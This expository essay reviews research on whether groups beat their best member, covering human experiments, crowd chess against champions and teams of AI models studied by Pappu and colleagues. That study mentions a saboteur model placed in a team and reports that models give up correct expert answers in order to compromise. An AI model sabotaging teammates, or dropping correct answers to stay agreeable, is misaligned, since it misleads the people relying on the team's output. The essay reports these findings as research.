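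They seem to have done so by asking better questions. Each trial by a group of three gave a perfect reasoner enough information to work out 1.6 more letters on average, compared with 1.2 for the best of three individuals. Groups of three may also have caught more errors. Only 20% of them repeated an equation, sometimes in a rearranged form, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals. But there were only ten groups of three, so this difference could be due to chance, and groups that finish sooner have fewer opportunities to repeat themselves.

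It is unclear why a third person should help so much more than a second. Wiley and Jensen suggest that groups of three examine proposals more critically, and they had earlier seen partners in pairs passively accept each other's statements. Groups of three did well even if only one member could solve a separate algebra problem, whereas pairs needed both members to be able to solve it. But this comparison is based on only four groups of three.

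Both experiments counted trials rather than working time. Three people working on each equation together put more labor into it than one person does, so an individual who took three times as long over every trial might close some of the gap. Even so, these groups apparently reasoned better than their best member would have alone, rather than simply producing more.

### Harder problems

Groups have less of an advantage when they can check whether an answer is acceptable but not whether it is the best. In the room-assignment task that Almaatouq and colleagues used, anyone can see whether an arrangement of students violates a constraint, but it is hard to tell whether a better arrangement exists. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints.

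In the experiment, 1,200 people first did several of the tasks alone. Then 828 of them returned for new tasks, some working alone and the others in groups of three. The researchers compared the groups with sets of three solo workers. To make the baseline fair, they chose the best member of each set beforehand from past results, as a manager would.

The groups found better arrangements than a randomly chosen individual, but scored slightly lower than the individual with the best past score. They tried more arrangements than the top scorers, worked faster and searched more widely, but the best arrangements they found were no better. They submitted an arrangement worse than the best they had found 14% of the time, compared with 6% for top scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the top scorers may have understood the problem better and so could reject bad arrangements without trying them.

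The groups' advantage on the complex versions was speed. At every level of complexity, they lost time by continuing to explore after they had found their best arrangement, and then by agreeing to stop. The lost time stayed about the same as the problems got harder, but the time they saved in reaching their best arrangement grew, and on the complex versions it exceeded the time they lost.

Groups were more "efficient" than the most efficient individual, but efficiency here means the score divided by the time taken. Most scores were between 80% and 100% of the maximum, while times ranged from one to ten minutes, so the measure mostly reflects speed. It also leaves out labor. A group of three that takes as long as the fastest individual uses three times as much working time. On complex problems these groups were faster, but they did not think more deeply than their best member.

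### Twenty tasks compared

Experiments on a single task can make groups look brilliant or useless, depending on the task. In *The Task Space*, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues (2026) aimed to compare many tasks under the same conditions. They collected 102 tasks from published research and described them using 24 features, such as whether a task has a provably correct answer and whether people can usefully split it into parts. Online workers rated the tasks on almost all of these features. Several of the rating questions came from Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability.

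They then chose 20 varied tasks and made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each. They recruited 1,231 people online. Of these, 193 worked alone and the rest worked in 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. The 20 tasks, three difficulty levels and two group sizes made 120 conditions in which to compare groups against the same number of people working alone.

| Standard | Tasks in which groups met it | Conditions in which groups met it |
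|---|---|---|
| Better than the average member (weak synergy) | 19 of 20 | 93% |
| Better than the best member (strong synergy) | 5 of 20 | 26% |

Across the conditions, group results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. The best individual seems to have been whoever scored highest on the task itself, so luck probably raised that person's score somewhat, especially in groups of six. Even with some allowance for this, strong synergy was the exception.

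Groups beat their best member at making words from a set of letters, and were also very good at unscrambling anagrams. At typing and room assignment, they beat only the average member. They had no advantage at whac-a-mole, a test of quick reactions, or at judging the motion of dots on a screen. The result for the dots is a little surprising, because Bahrami and colleagues found that pairs beat their better member at a visual task when the two had similar ability. Greater difficulty increased the groups' advantage over the average member in room assignment, but reduced their advantage in whac-a-mole.

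Having a demonstrably correct answer was the task feature that best predicted a group's advantage. The need for creative ideas was second, and whether people could divide the task into parts was third, with much less influence. Uncertainty about whether a solution would work reduced the advantage, and groups did particularly badly at a moral dilemma. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that pooling different perspectives is very inefficient and can lead to conflict, although people often expect it to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

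Making words and writing advertisements are both creative tasks, but only making words produced strong synergy. Group members could easily check whether a string of letters was an English word, so they added their words to a common list. When writing advertisements, the groups spent their time debating which one would attract more customers, because that is hard to judge.

To test these predictions, Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and applied it to the other five. It predicted the ratio of the group's score to the best individual's with a typical error of 0.28. A model that used a traditional classification of tasks had an error of 0.37, which was no better than ignoring the task. An error of 0.28 is still large when the greatest advantage was 60%. The ranking of features is also tentative, because Hu and colleagues had only 15 tasks to learn the effects of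 24 features from, and they did not vary the features independently. The importance of correct answers is easier to believe because it agrees with Laughlin's work and with a review of 21 other studies, which found that groups showed collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks.

Some of the strong synergy comes from having more people. When participants invented ways to group foods, the groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three or six people working separately could have produced up to three or six times as many as that individual, if they all matched the best individual and never repeated each other. The same is probably true of making words. A group that beats its best member by writing a longer list has greater throughput, but each idea may be one that a single person could easily have had. The letters-to-numbers problem is better evidence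 of improved reasoning, because a group must agree on one equation and one guess at a time.

### The limits of short tasks with strangers

All of these experiments used brief problems that people could attempt with little or no training. The room assignment task had a ten-minute limit. Hu and colleagues point out that real teams do specialized work within long projects and must respond to changing conditions.

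Experiments that use groups of strangers may underestimate groups. Strangers have little time to learn who is good at what or to settle on a way of making decisions. They also don't bring the complementary expertise of, say, a structural engineer and an avionics engineer, who can't do each other's jobs. In organizations, much of the benefit of working together may come from such specialization.

The experiments may also overstate how well groups do against their best members, because those members are not very exceptional. On a normal curve, the most capable of six people is on average only 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the most capable of the 777's 4,200 engineers would be about 3.6 above it. A few ordinary colleagues can probably add less to that engineer's work than to that of the best of six strangers. A ten-minute task also cannot show whether a group can reach an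 insight that would take its most capable member years.

### The collective intelligence factor

The idea of a "c-factor" in groups comes from research on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a common factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar pattern in groups. They found that the c-factor was only weakly related to members' own intelligence, and more closely related to their social sensitivity and how evenly they shared the conversation. The 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others that supported the factor also concluded that how members work together predicts it better than their individual skill does.

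Critics dispute both the factor and its explanation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed the earlier data in 2017 and found little support for a single factor behind performance on the different tasks. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported new experiments in which groups did better mainly because their members were more intelligent. They found no independent role for social sensitivity. If Bates and Gupta are right, the best way to build a team is to recruit intelligent people, whereas Riedl and colleagues' results suggest paying more attention to how the team works.

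But neither side's conclusion would show that groups can exceed their best member, because the c-factor only compares groups with one another. If every group scored 20 points lower on every task, the factor would not change, even if the drop put every group below its best member. Groups of three could also beat their best member at the letters-to-numbers problem even if there were no c-factor. To find out whether groups with a high c-factor outperform their best members, researchers would also have to test the members alone on comparable tasks.

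## What groups lose through discussion

Groups rarely do as well as they could. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner expressed this as an equation, in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made the best use of its members' knowledge and abilities. BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks, gives a later version that adds process gains. This version allows for groups like those in the letters-to-numbers experiments, which did better than any member did alone.

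Both a group's potential productivity and the harm from process losses depend on the task. Eight people pulling a rope could in principle pull eight times as hard as one, so they can waste half their strength and still easily beat the strongest member. But if a group has to settle on one answer and a member already has the right one, the group can at best match that member, and any process loss makes it do worse.

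### Effort and coordination

The classic example of process loss comes from Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured how hard men could pull. One man averaged 63 kg, three together pulled 160 kg (85% of their combined individual strength) and eight pulled 248 kg (49%). For decades, psychologists knew these results only from a short German summary. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article, which Ringelmann published in 1913 using data from the 1880s. He mainly blamed poor coordination for the loss, although he knew that motivation might matter too.

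Steiner also emphasized coordination. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate, and the force Ringelmann's groups lost was almost exactly proportional to this number, at about 15% of one man's pull per pair. But if this pattern continued, the total pull would peak at seven or eight men and fall to nothing at fifteen, which is hard to believe.

*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) separated coordination from effort. The researchers first repeated the experiment with 102 students, using footrests and a taut rope to prevent slipping. Pairs reached 91% of their combined strength, groups of three 82% and groups of six 78%. The researchers then blindfolded 36 other students, who always pulled alone while accomplices behind them swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion. These students pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they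 had one partner, 85% when they thought they had two and 86% when they thought they had five. They had nobody to coordinate with, so they must have been trying less hard. Reduced effort seems to explain most of the loss in the real groups, although the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, suggested another possible explanation, which was that the students might have pulled harder alone because everyone not pulling watched, giving them a larger audience. They kept the audience constant and had students shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Real groups of six produced 36% of the combined sound pressure expected from their members' solo shouts. Students who shouted alone but believed five others were shouting with them produced 74% of their solo level. So in groups of six, reduced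 effort accounted for 26 percentage points of the loss and poor coordination for another 38. Some of the coordination loss occurred because sound waves partly cancel out, which has no obvious counterpart in thinking.

Latane and colleagues called people's reduced effort in groups "social loafing". They suggested that people loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, because each member of a group of n then gets only 1/n of the credit for trying harder.

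### Waiting to speak

Thinking aloud in a group creates a coordination problem. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared people talking together with the same number of people working separately. In 18 of them, the people working separately produced more ideas in total. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. None of the experiments supported the claim that Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, made in a 1957 book that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

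Diehl and Stroebe tested whether brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas because of loafing, fear of criticism or having to take turns. Loafing had some effect. In one experiment, groups of four produced 52.5 ideas on average when told that the researchers would assess each person individually, against 34.5 when told that they would assess the group. But four people working separately produced 102 and 82 ideas under the same two instructions. Each condition had only two groups, so the exact figures are unreliable.

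In the last experiment, 60 students were asked for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms, where lights showed when another member of their group was speaking, and could speak only when the lights were off.

| Arrangement | Different ideas from four people in 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Talking face to face | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear each other | 37.7 |
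| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear each other | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms with lights, speaking at any time | 102.7 |
| Working alone without lights | 106.0 |

Each figure is an average of only three groups, but the gap is large. The students who took turns without hearing each other could not be distracted or intimidated by anyone's ideas, yet they produced less than half as many ideas as those who spoke freely. The face-to-face groups also had time to spare, since they were silent for about a quarter of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that waiting to speak interferes with thinking of further ideas.

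Since four people working alone produced 106 different ideas, each must have produced at least 26 on average. The face-to-face groups therefore produced at most about twice as many ideas as the average person, with four times the labor. Discussion reduced the number of ideas, but it is less clear that it made them worse. In the earlier experiments, groups had lower total quality, which largely reflects the number of ideas, but showed no consistent pattern in average quality or in the number of good ideas.

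### Facts that never come up

Discussion should be most valuable when each member knows something that the others don't. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between options A and B. Seven points favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing.

| Member | Points for A that this member knows | Points for B that this member knows |
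|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 7 points | 4 points |

Each member initially prefers B by four points to three, although A is better by seven to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Voting would not reveal that A is better, because everyone would vote for B, and weighting the votes by confidence would not help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes this point with a similar example about a criminal suspect. The members can find the right answer only by sharing what they know, and if they do, the group will do better than any member would alone.

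A fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any point they know. A point known to one member then comes up 30% of the time, and a point known to all three comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). On average the group would hear about 2.5 of the seven points for A and 2.6 of the four for B, so the options would look about equal. Stasser and Titus expected a further bias, because people tend to argue for the option they already prefer.

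They tested this by having groups of four students choose a student body president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good qualities and the others had four each. When every student received all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student received only two of that candidate's eight good qualities, but all the bad ones, only 18% of 38 groups did, even though the members of each group had all the information between them. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. All seven groups that chose correctly had at least two members who preferred the best candidate before the discussion, so there is no sign that discussion led any group without that support to the right answer.

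A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information, as Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) report in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Financial incentives do not seem to help. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave each quality an explicit score and paid people for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still did worse than chance.

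In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, however, 23 of 44 groups found the best of three candidates for a university post. The researchers had told the groups that one candidate was clearly best and that every attribute counted equally. The successful groups did not talk for significantly longer than the others. The content of the discussion may matter more. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much it discussed facts that only one member had known at the start.

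### Failing to follow the expert

A group can also choose the wrong answer when one member has the right one and says so. In experiments by Bahrami and colleagues on faint images, pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* distinguishes this from social loafing, since both partners were in the room whether or not their abilities matched. The better observers presumably tried just as hard, but the pair gave too much weight to the weaker partner's judgment.

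Pappu and colleagues studied this problem in their teams of four AI models, where they could control which member was the expert. The researchers measured the team's shortfall as a "relative synergy gap":

(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

For tasks scored by errors, the gap is (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error.

The teams took five tests of 100 questions each: MMLU Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam.

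| Test | Strongest single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one model right | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% (GPT-5) | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% (o4-mini) | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 52% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% (GPT-5) | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% (GPT-4o-mini) | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% |

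The losses of up to 41.1% that Pappu and colleagues report in their abstract come from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract says they occurred "even when explicitly told who the expert is". The losses are measured against an ideal score that counts a question as correct if at least one model got it right. When the researchers named an expert for each question, the gaps fell to between 4% and 24%, and the teams beat the strongest single model on four of the five tests. That comparison was unfair, because the researchers chose the expert for each question based on which models had answered it correctly.

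Without this help, the teams were about level with the strongest model on four tests and clearly worse on MATH-500. The MATH-500 team included two very weak members, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got 37.5% and 33.5% right alone. The teams averaged 60.8% over the five tests, compared with 63.8% for the strongest single models and 55% for a majority vote without discussion. Discussion improved on voting, but anyone who knew which model to pick for each test would have done slightly better with far less computation.

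Other researchers are more pessimistic about discussion between models. According to Pappu and colleagues, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that nearly all the benefit of debate came from the final vote, and Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that teams did not outperform strong individual models. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave models 65 hidden-profile tasks and found that they failed in ways similar to human groups. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the results may not apply to teams of current models.

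### Finding an expert and using one

A team may do worse than its expert would alone, either because it does not know who the expert is or because it does not make proper use of the expert. Pappu and colleagues measured the first problem by how much the team improved when told who the expert was, and the second by how far the team then still fell short of the expert working alone.

In the exercise about a crash on the Moon, one model had the official reasoning for the ranking. Its error was about 15 points when it worked alone, while the team's was 25.1 points without knowing who the expert was and 25.4 after being told. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from failing to use the expert. Pappu and colleagues conclude that this failure is the main obstacle in general, but their test results don't support so broad a claim. Naming the expert closed 9 of the 11.3 points between the team and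 the ideal on SimpleQA, and 12 of 16 on MATH-500, so finding the expert seems to have been the harder part for these questions.

The ranking exercises used small, cheap models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini), which tended to compromise. In transcripts of the Moon exercise, teams did worse when non-experts proposed a middle position (a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the gap) and when the expert made concessions (0.58). They did better when non-experts deferred. The pattern was similar in an exercise about a student election but not statistically significant in one about a yacht fire.

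Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that larger teams fell further short of their expert in all three exercises, even when the team knew who the expert was. Simple averaging would have this effect, because an expert has half of the influence in a team of two but only an eighth in a team of eight. This dilution may also explain why the saboteur did little harm, even though it started from the worst possible ranking. The researchers suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not run a comparison with models that lacked such training.

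Pappu and colleagues base their contrast with human teams on experiments by Bonner and colleagues (2002) and by Yetton and Bottger (1982, 1983). They add that human teams usually beat only their average member when they don't know who the expert is, so people too may have trouble finding the right person to follow.

### What helps

Letting people think of ideas separately is the most effective remedy for waiting to speak, and it roughly doubled their output in Diehl and Stroebe's last experiment. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the best improvements to group sessions had only raised people's output to what they would have produced alone.

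Preparing separately may also help with hidden profiles. People mention more of the facts that only they know if someone asks them to recall the relevant information before the meeting, according to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarizes a 2004 review. But Stasser and Titus had every student write down what they remembered about the candidates just before the discussion, and most of their groups still chose the wrong candidate.

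Telling a group who knows what can make a large difference. In one version of Pappu and colleagues' election exercise, each of the four models had the hidden facts about a different candidate. The team's error was 66% higher than that of a single model with all the facts. Once the researchers told the team which model knew about which candidate, the excess fell to 17%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But similar information hardly helped in the Moon exercise, where the excess fell only from 113% to 110%. The results may have differed because candidates can be assessed one at a time, whereas a ranking requires the team to weigh one model's items against another's.

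A group that has identified its expert can be told to defer to that expert. An automated search for better instructions for the models in the Moon exercise produced the instruction to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6, and left the discussion with almost no purpose.

Averaging the judgments of a few people with good track records worked well in the data that Mannes and colleagues analyzed, and it avoids relying entirely on one person. But it would not help with a hidden profile, where even the members with the best records start out preferring the wrong option.

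## Teams against individuals in chess and Go

In most of the experiments so far, strangers worked on short tasks, and even the best of them were not exceptional. Chess and Go are a harder test because teams that included some of the world's strongest players have played world champions, in one case for four months.

These games suit the question well. The team has to settle on one move at a time, so it cannot win just by producing more ideas, and there is no doubt about who won. Chess players also have ratings, which identify a team's strongest member before the game instead of afterwards. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

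1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points is worth 64% and a lead of 400 points 91%.

### Kasparov versus the World

On June 21, 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov began a game against the World Team, which anyone could join on Microsoft's gaming website. The two sides moved on alternate days, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Four players aged 14 to 19, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, each recommended a move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

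Few of the 50,000 participants did much analysis. According to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), roughly 5,000 people voted on a given move, and 90–95% of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. The others used an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. Some voters barely knew the rules. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes in *Kasparov versus the World* that on one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Bad votes did little harm because they tended to scatter over many moves, while most people chose among the coaches' suggestions.

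### How Krush organized the crowd

Krush was 15 and the US women's champion, but she was not the highest-rated coach. Her influence began with the tenth move, when she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in any recorded game. She had found it while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) recounts how she went over it with her trainers, introduced it on the bulletin board and told Pähtz that she would propose it. Pähtz recommended it too, and it won with 53% of the vote. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". The team examined and adopted an idea that one person had found.

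Krush then maintained a public analysis tree showing the possible moves from the current position, the replies to each and the replies to those, with the best arguments and refutations anyone had found. Contributors could see which lines others had already refuted, so they wasted less effort on them. The tree also made good moves easier to demonstrate, since a doubtful voter could play through a line and see what went wrong.

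Stronger players began to send Krush their ideas. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the World's 15th move. Alexander Khalifman of the GM School, a group of grandmasters in St. Petersburg, found a subtle pawn move for the 18th. Krush supported it, and it won the vote by 43% to 35%, although the other three coaches preferred something else. On the 19th move, players on the bulletin board found a flaw in the GM School's analysis, and the World played their choice instead.

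The voters adopted Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, twice by less than one percentage point. Over those moves, they were largely approving what she and her network had worked out. Nielsen argues that she made better recommendations than some stronger players because she knew more of what everyone else had found. If so, the crowd did well by following its best-informed member, even though she was not its best player.

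Both sides used computers, and some of the voters pooled theirs to analyze positions. Kasparov had a strong program, Deep Junior, and consulted two other players, Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman. He also read the World Team's bulletin board during the game. So the "individual" was a small team that could see its opponent's plans.

### How the voting broke down

After 50 moves each side had a queen and only a few pawns. Chess programs of the time were nearly useless in such positions, but later programs have solved this one and found it was a draw with best play.

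On the 51st move the voters rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in 40 moves, by 39% to 34%. Someone claimed to have rigged the vote, and Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Another participant then disproved this by single-handedly producing 5% of the vote for a pointless queen sacrifice. The voters went against Krush again on the 52nd move. On the 58th, her recommendation arrived late because of an email problem, and the voters chose a move that people on the bulletin board already knew would lose. On the next turn they voted to give away the queen in protest. Microsoft threw out that result, citing ballot stuffing.

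These votes may have made the defense harder, but the decisive mistake was the 54th move, a pawn sacrifice that Krush herself recommended. The complete analysis shows that the game was still a draw after the 52nd move and lost by the 58th. Bacrot had suggested one queen move and Felecan and Pähtz another, and either would have held the draw. The World Team had come to rely on Krush as its coordinator, and it followed her recommendation over those of the other three coaches.

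### Other crowds

Several other crowds have played a champion or a future champion.

| Year | Opponent | Crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Karpov won easily |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | Players on a Norwegian news site | Draw in 31 moves |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | Players from Norway | Carlsen won |
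| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 | Anand won in 24 moves |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | About 143,000 | Draw in 32 moves |

Nielsen attributes the difference between the 1996 and 1999 results to better coordination. Team size alone does not explain the results, since Anand faced more opponents than Kasparov did, yet Anand sacrificed a rook and checkmated them on the 24th move. Luke McShane (2024) reproduces the game.

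Carlsen's 2025 game lasted from April 4 to May 20, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. It used a variant called Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorized openings. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the World nearly lost a piece on the fifth move, when a bishop blunder got 35% of the vote, only about 700 votes fewer than the move that was chosen. Carlsen thought he had a slight advantage early on but said that later "they didn't give me a single chance". Dane Mattson, one of the five coaches, said that the players became better organized and started watching for moves that might lose the game. The figure of 143,000 also exaggerates the size of this team, since the crowd cast 508,000 votes in total and the average participant therefore voted only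 three or four times.

Apart from the game against the 11-year-old, these crowds scored half a point in five games against current or former world champions. That 10% score corresponds to a rating about 380 points below the opponent's. Five games by five different crowds are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they do not suggest that crowds are stronger than champions.

### Five Go champions against AlphaGo

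In May 2017, five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, in Wuzhen. All five (Zhou Ruiyang, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing) had been world champions. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) reported that they had a separate board for trying out variations, and described their style as "very balanced". They resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* judged that they never had a chance, and suggested that playing five against one had put them under more pressure.

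AlphaGo was too strong for the match to show whether consultation helped. If it was 1,000 rating points stronger than each of the five players, and working together made them 200 points stronger than any one of them, that large gain would have raised their expected score only from 0.3% to 1%. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) quotes one of the five, Shi Yue, describing the games that AlphaGo had played against itself as "like nothing I've ever seen before".

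### Comparing a team with its own best player

These games, which people cite in debates about whether corporations are superhuman, do not show whether a team can out-think its best member, because Kasparov, Carlsen and AlphaGo did not belong to the teams they faced. A team could lose to Kasparov and still be stronger than everyone in it. Another could draw with Carlsen while playing no better than the grandmaster who advised it. A test for strong synergy would have to compare the team with its own strongest player.

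In 1999 the strongest regular contributor was probably Khalifman, who took a break from the game to play in Las Vegas, where he won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation. Kasparov held a rival title. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Khalifman about 150 rating points below Kasparov, which implies an expected score of about 30%. So one might expect roughly the same result, a hard-fought loss, from Khalifman playing alone.

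Nielsen thinks the World Team was stronger than any individual in it, and arguably stronger than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. The commenter argued instead that the slow pace had reduced Kasparov's advantage. Much of that advantage lay in preparing openings and calculating in his head, which matter less when opponents have a day to look things up and move pieces around on a board. The commenter himself found it hard to beat people rated 1,000 points below him at a move a day, although he could have beaten them blindfolded in an ordinary game. The slow pace would therefore have narrowed the gap for a single opponent too. Separating the effect of teamwork from that of time would have required Khalifman to play Kasparov alone, at the same pace and with the same computers.

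At a move a day, the commenter would have bet on three grandmasters rated around 2500 to beat Kasparov, and he thought two would be about an even match, but he doubted that the thousands of other voters added much. His doubt seems plausible, although it is only one player's guess, and Krush insisted that she had received useful ideas from many people.

Another problem in 2025 was that free chess programs were far stronger than Carlsen. A few participants could have secretly consulted one and influenced the discussion, and nobody could easily tell whether they had. The coaches also complicate matters, because a crowd that mostly votes for a grandmaster's suggestion may play like a grandmaster without contributing anything.

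Single games are also very weak evidence. If a team were 50 rating points stronger than its best member, it would score about 57% against that person. With half the games drawn, it would take roughly 100 games to distinguish that score reliably from 50%. Played one after another at four months each, 100 games would take more than 30 years.

The best evidence for strong synergy in the 1999 game is that the team's key ideas came from different people. Krush supplied the key idea on the 10th move, Speelman on the 15th and Khalifman on the 18th, and participants on the bulletin board corrected the GM School on the 19th. A team that can pick the best idea each time may well play better than any of its members. But Khalifman might have found equally good moves by himself, and the 54th move shows that the team did not always pick the best idea.

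### Experiments with weaker players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language model on online chess games between people rated no higher than 1000. The model learned how often such players choose each move. When the researchers made it almost always play the most likely move, which amounts to a vote among those players, it played at a rating of about 1500. The rating formula predicts that it would score about 95% against the best of them. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, probably ones in which people blunder but don't all make the same blunder.

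This is strong synergy by a wide margin, though a neural network may do more than count votes, since it has to generalize to positions that nobody in its data faced. The gain disappeared with better players. A model trained on people rated up to 1300 again reached about 1500, but one trained on people rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the data. A vote among grandmasters might gain little, because they make fewer and perhaps more similar mistakes.

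Discussion has produced smaller and less reliable gains. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) gave three chess puzzles to each of 107 groups of two to five people. Each person chose one of five possible moves, discussed the puzzle with the group and chose again. The best move earned 1 point, the second-best 1/2 and so on down to 1/5. The average score rose from 0.473 before discussion to 0.552 after it. Choosing at random would have earned 0.457, so participants did little better than chance before they talked.

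The scores rose in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114. The gain was largest for tactical puzzles, in which a forced sequence wins material or gives checkmate, so a player can show the others why a move works. The overall improvement is weak synergy because it is a rise in the members' average score after they talked. Some groups found a better move than any member had chosen alone, while others gave up a good move during discussion.

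The most capable member of a chess team may be the wrong person to coordinate it. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) cites a comparison of the same people's results in ordinary tournaments and in "freestyle" ones, where they could use chess programs. The comparison concluded that people need not be top players to do well with a program, because playing with one takes different skills. Krush's success with the analysis tree fits that conclusion.

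### Sharing a StarCraft army

Another claim is that several players sharing control of one army in StarCraft, a real-time war video game, will lose to a single expert. Unlike chess players, StarCraft players don't take turns. They have to run an economy and fight in several places at once, so their attention is limited.

In 2015 Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, was preparing to add an "Archon Mode" in which two people control one side. Blizzard's *Legacy of the Void* gives the example of spreading out a group of marines while landing troops in two other places, which is very hard for one player to do. But the public contests described in PC Gamer's *Lessons from the StarCraft II* and Red Bull's *HuK and MC take the Battle Grounds Archon title* set pairs against pairs, so they did not test whether a pair plays better than one person.

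The most relevant evidence is an article for the website Team Liquid by the professional player Qxc. He was fairly confident that he could beat two players from the middle of the Masters league, one of the game's top divisions, because they would still choose worse strategies than he would. He thought two players near the top of that league might beat him. He and a partner had quickly beaten a player who volunteered to face them alone. In his view, the pair's advantage is small for the first five to eight minutes and then grows, because there is more to do than one person can manage. A pair's worst mistake is for both partners to command the same units, which then walk back and forth and achieve nothing.

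These are one professional's opinions and one anecdote, all about pairs. There seems to be no controlled test of the claim with pairs or larger teams. The limited evidence suggests that an expert can beat two much weaker players but would probably lose to two who are nearly as good. The pair would win mainly by doing more analysis in the same time, rather than by analyzing more deeply.

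## Dividing work among more people

A large organization, like a pair of StarCraft players, can attend to many things at once by splitting a job into parts, as Boeing did with the 777. It gains more when the parts are more independent, because people have to discuss anything that affects a colleague's part and wait for anything they need from it.

### Brooks's law

The best-known account of these limits is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and Brooks estimated the total effort from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 person-years. He objected to measuring jobs in "man-months" because the unit implies that twice as many people will finish in half the time. This holds for picking cotton but not for writing a large program. He called his conclusion Brooks's law: "Adding manpower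 to a late software project makes it later."

Experienced members have to train the newcomers, which takes time from their own work. The larger team also has more people to keep informed. As in Steiner's account of rope pulling, the number of pairs of members is n(n − 1)/2, which rises from 45 in a team of 10 to 1,225 in a team of 50. Some tasks cannot be split at all. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months regardless of how many women are assigned to it, and he thought much of debugging also had to be done in sequence.

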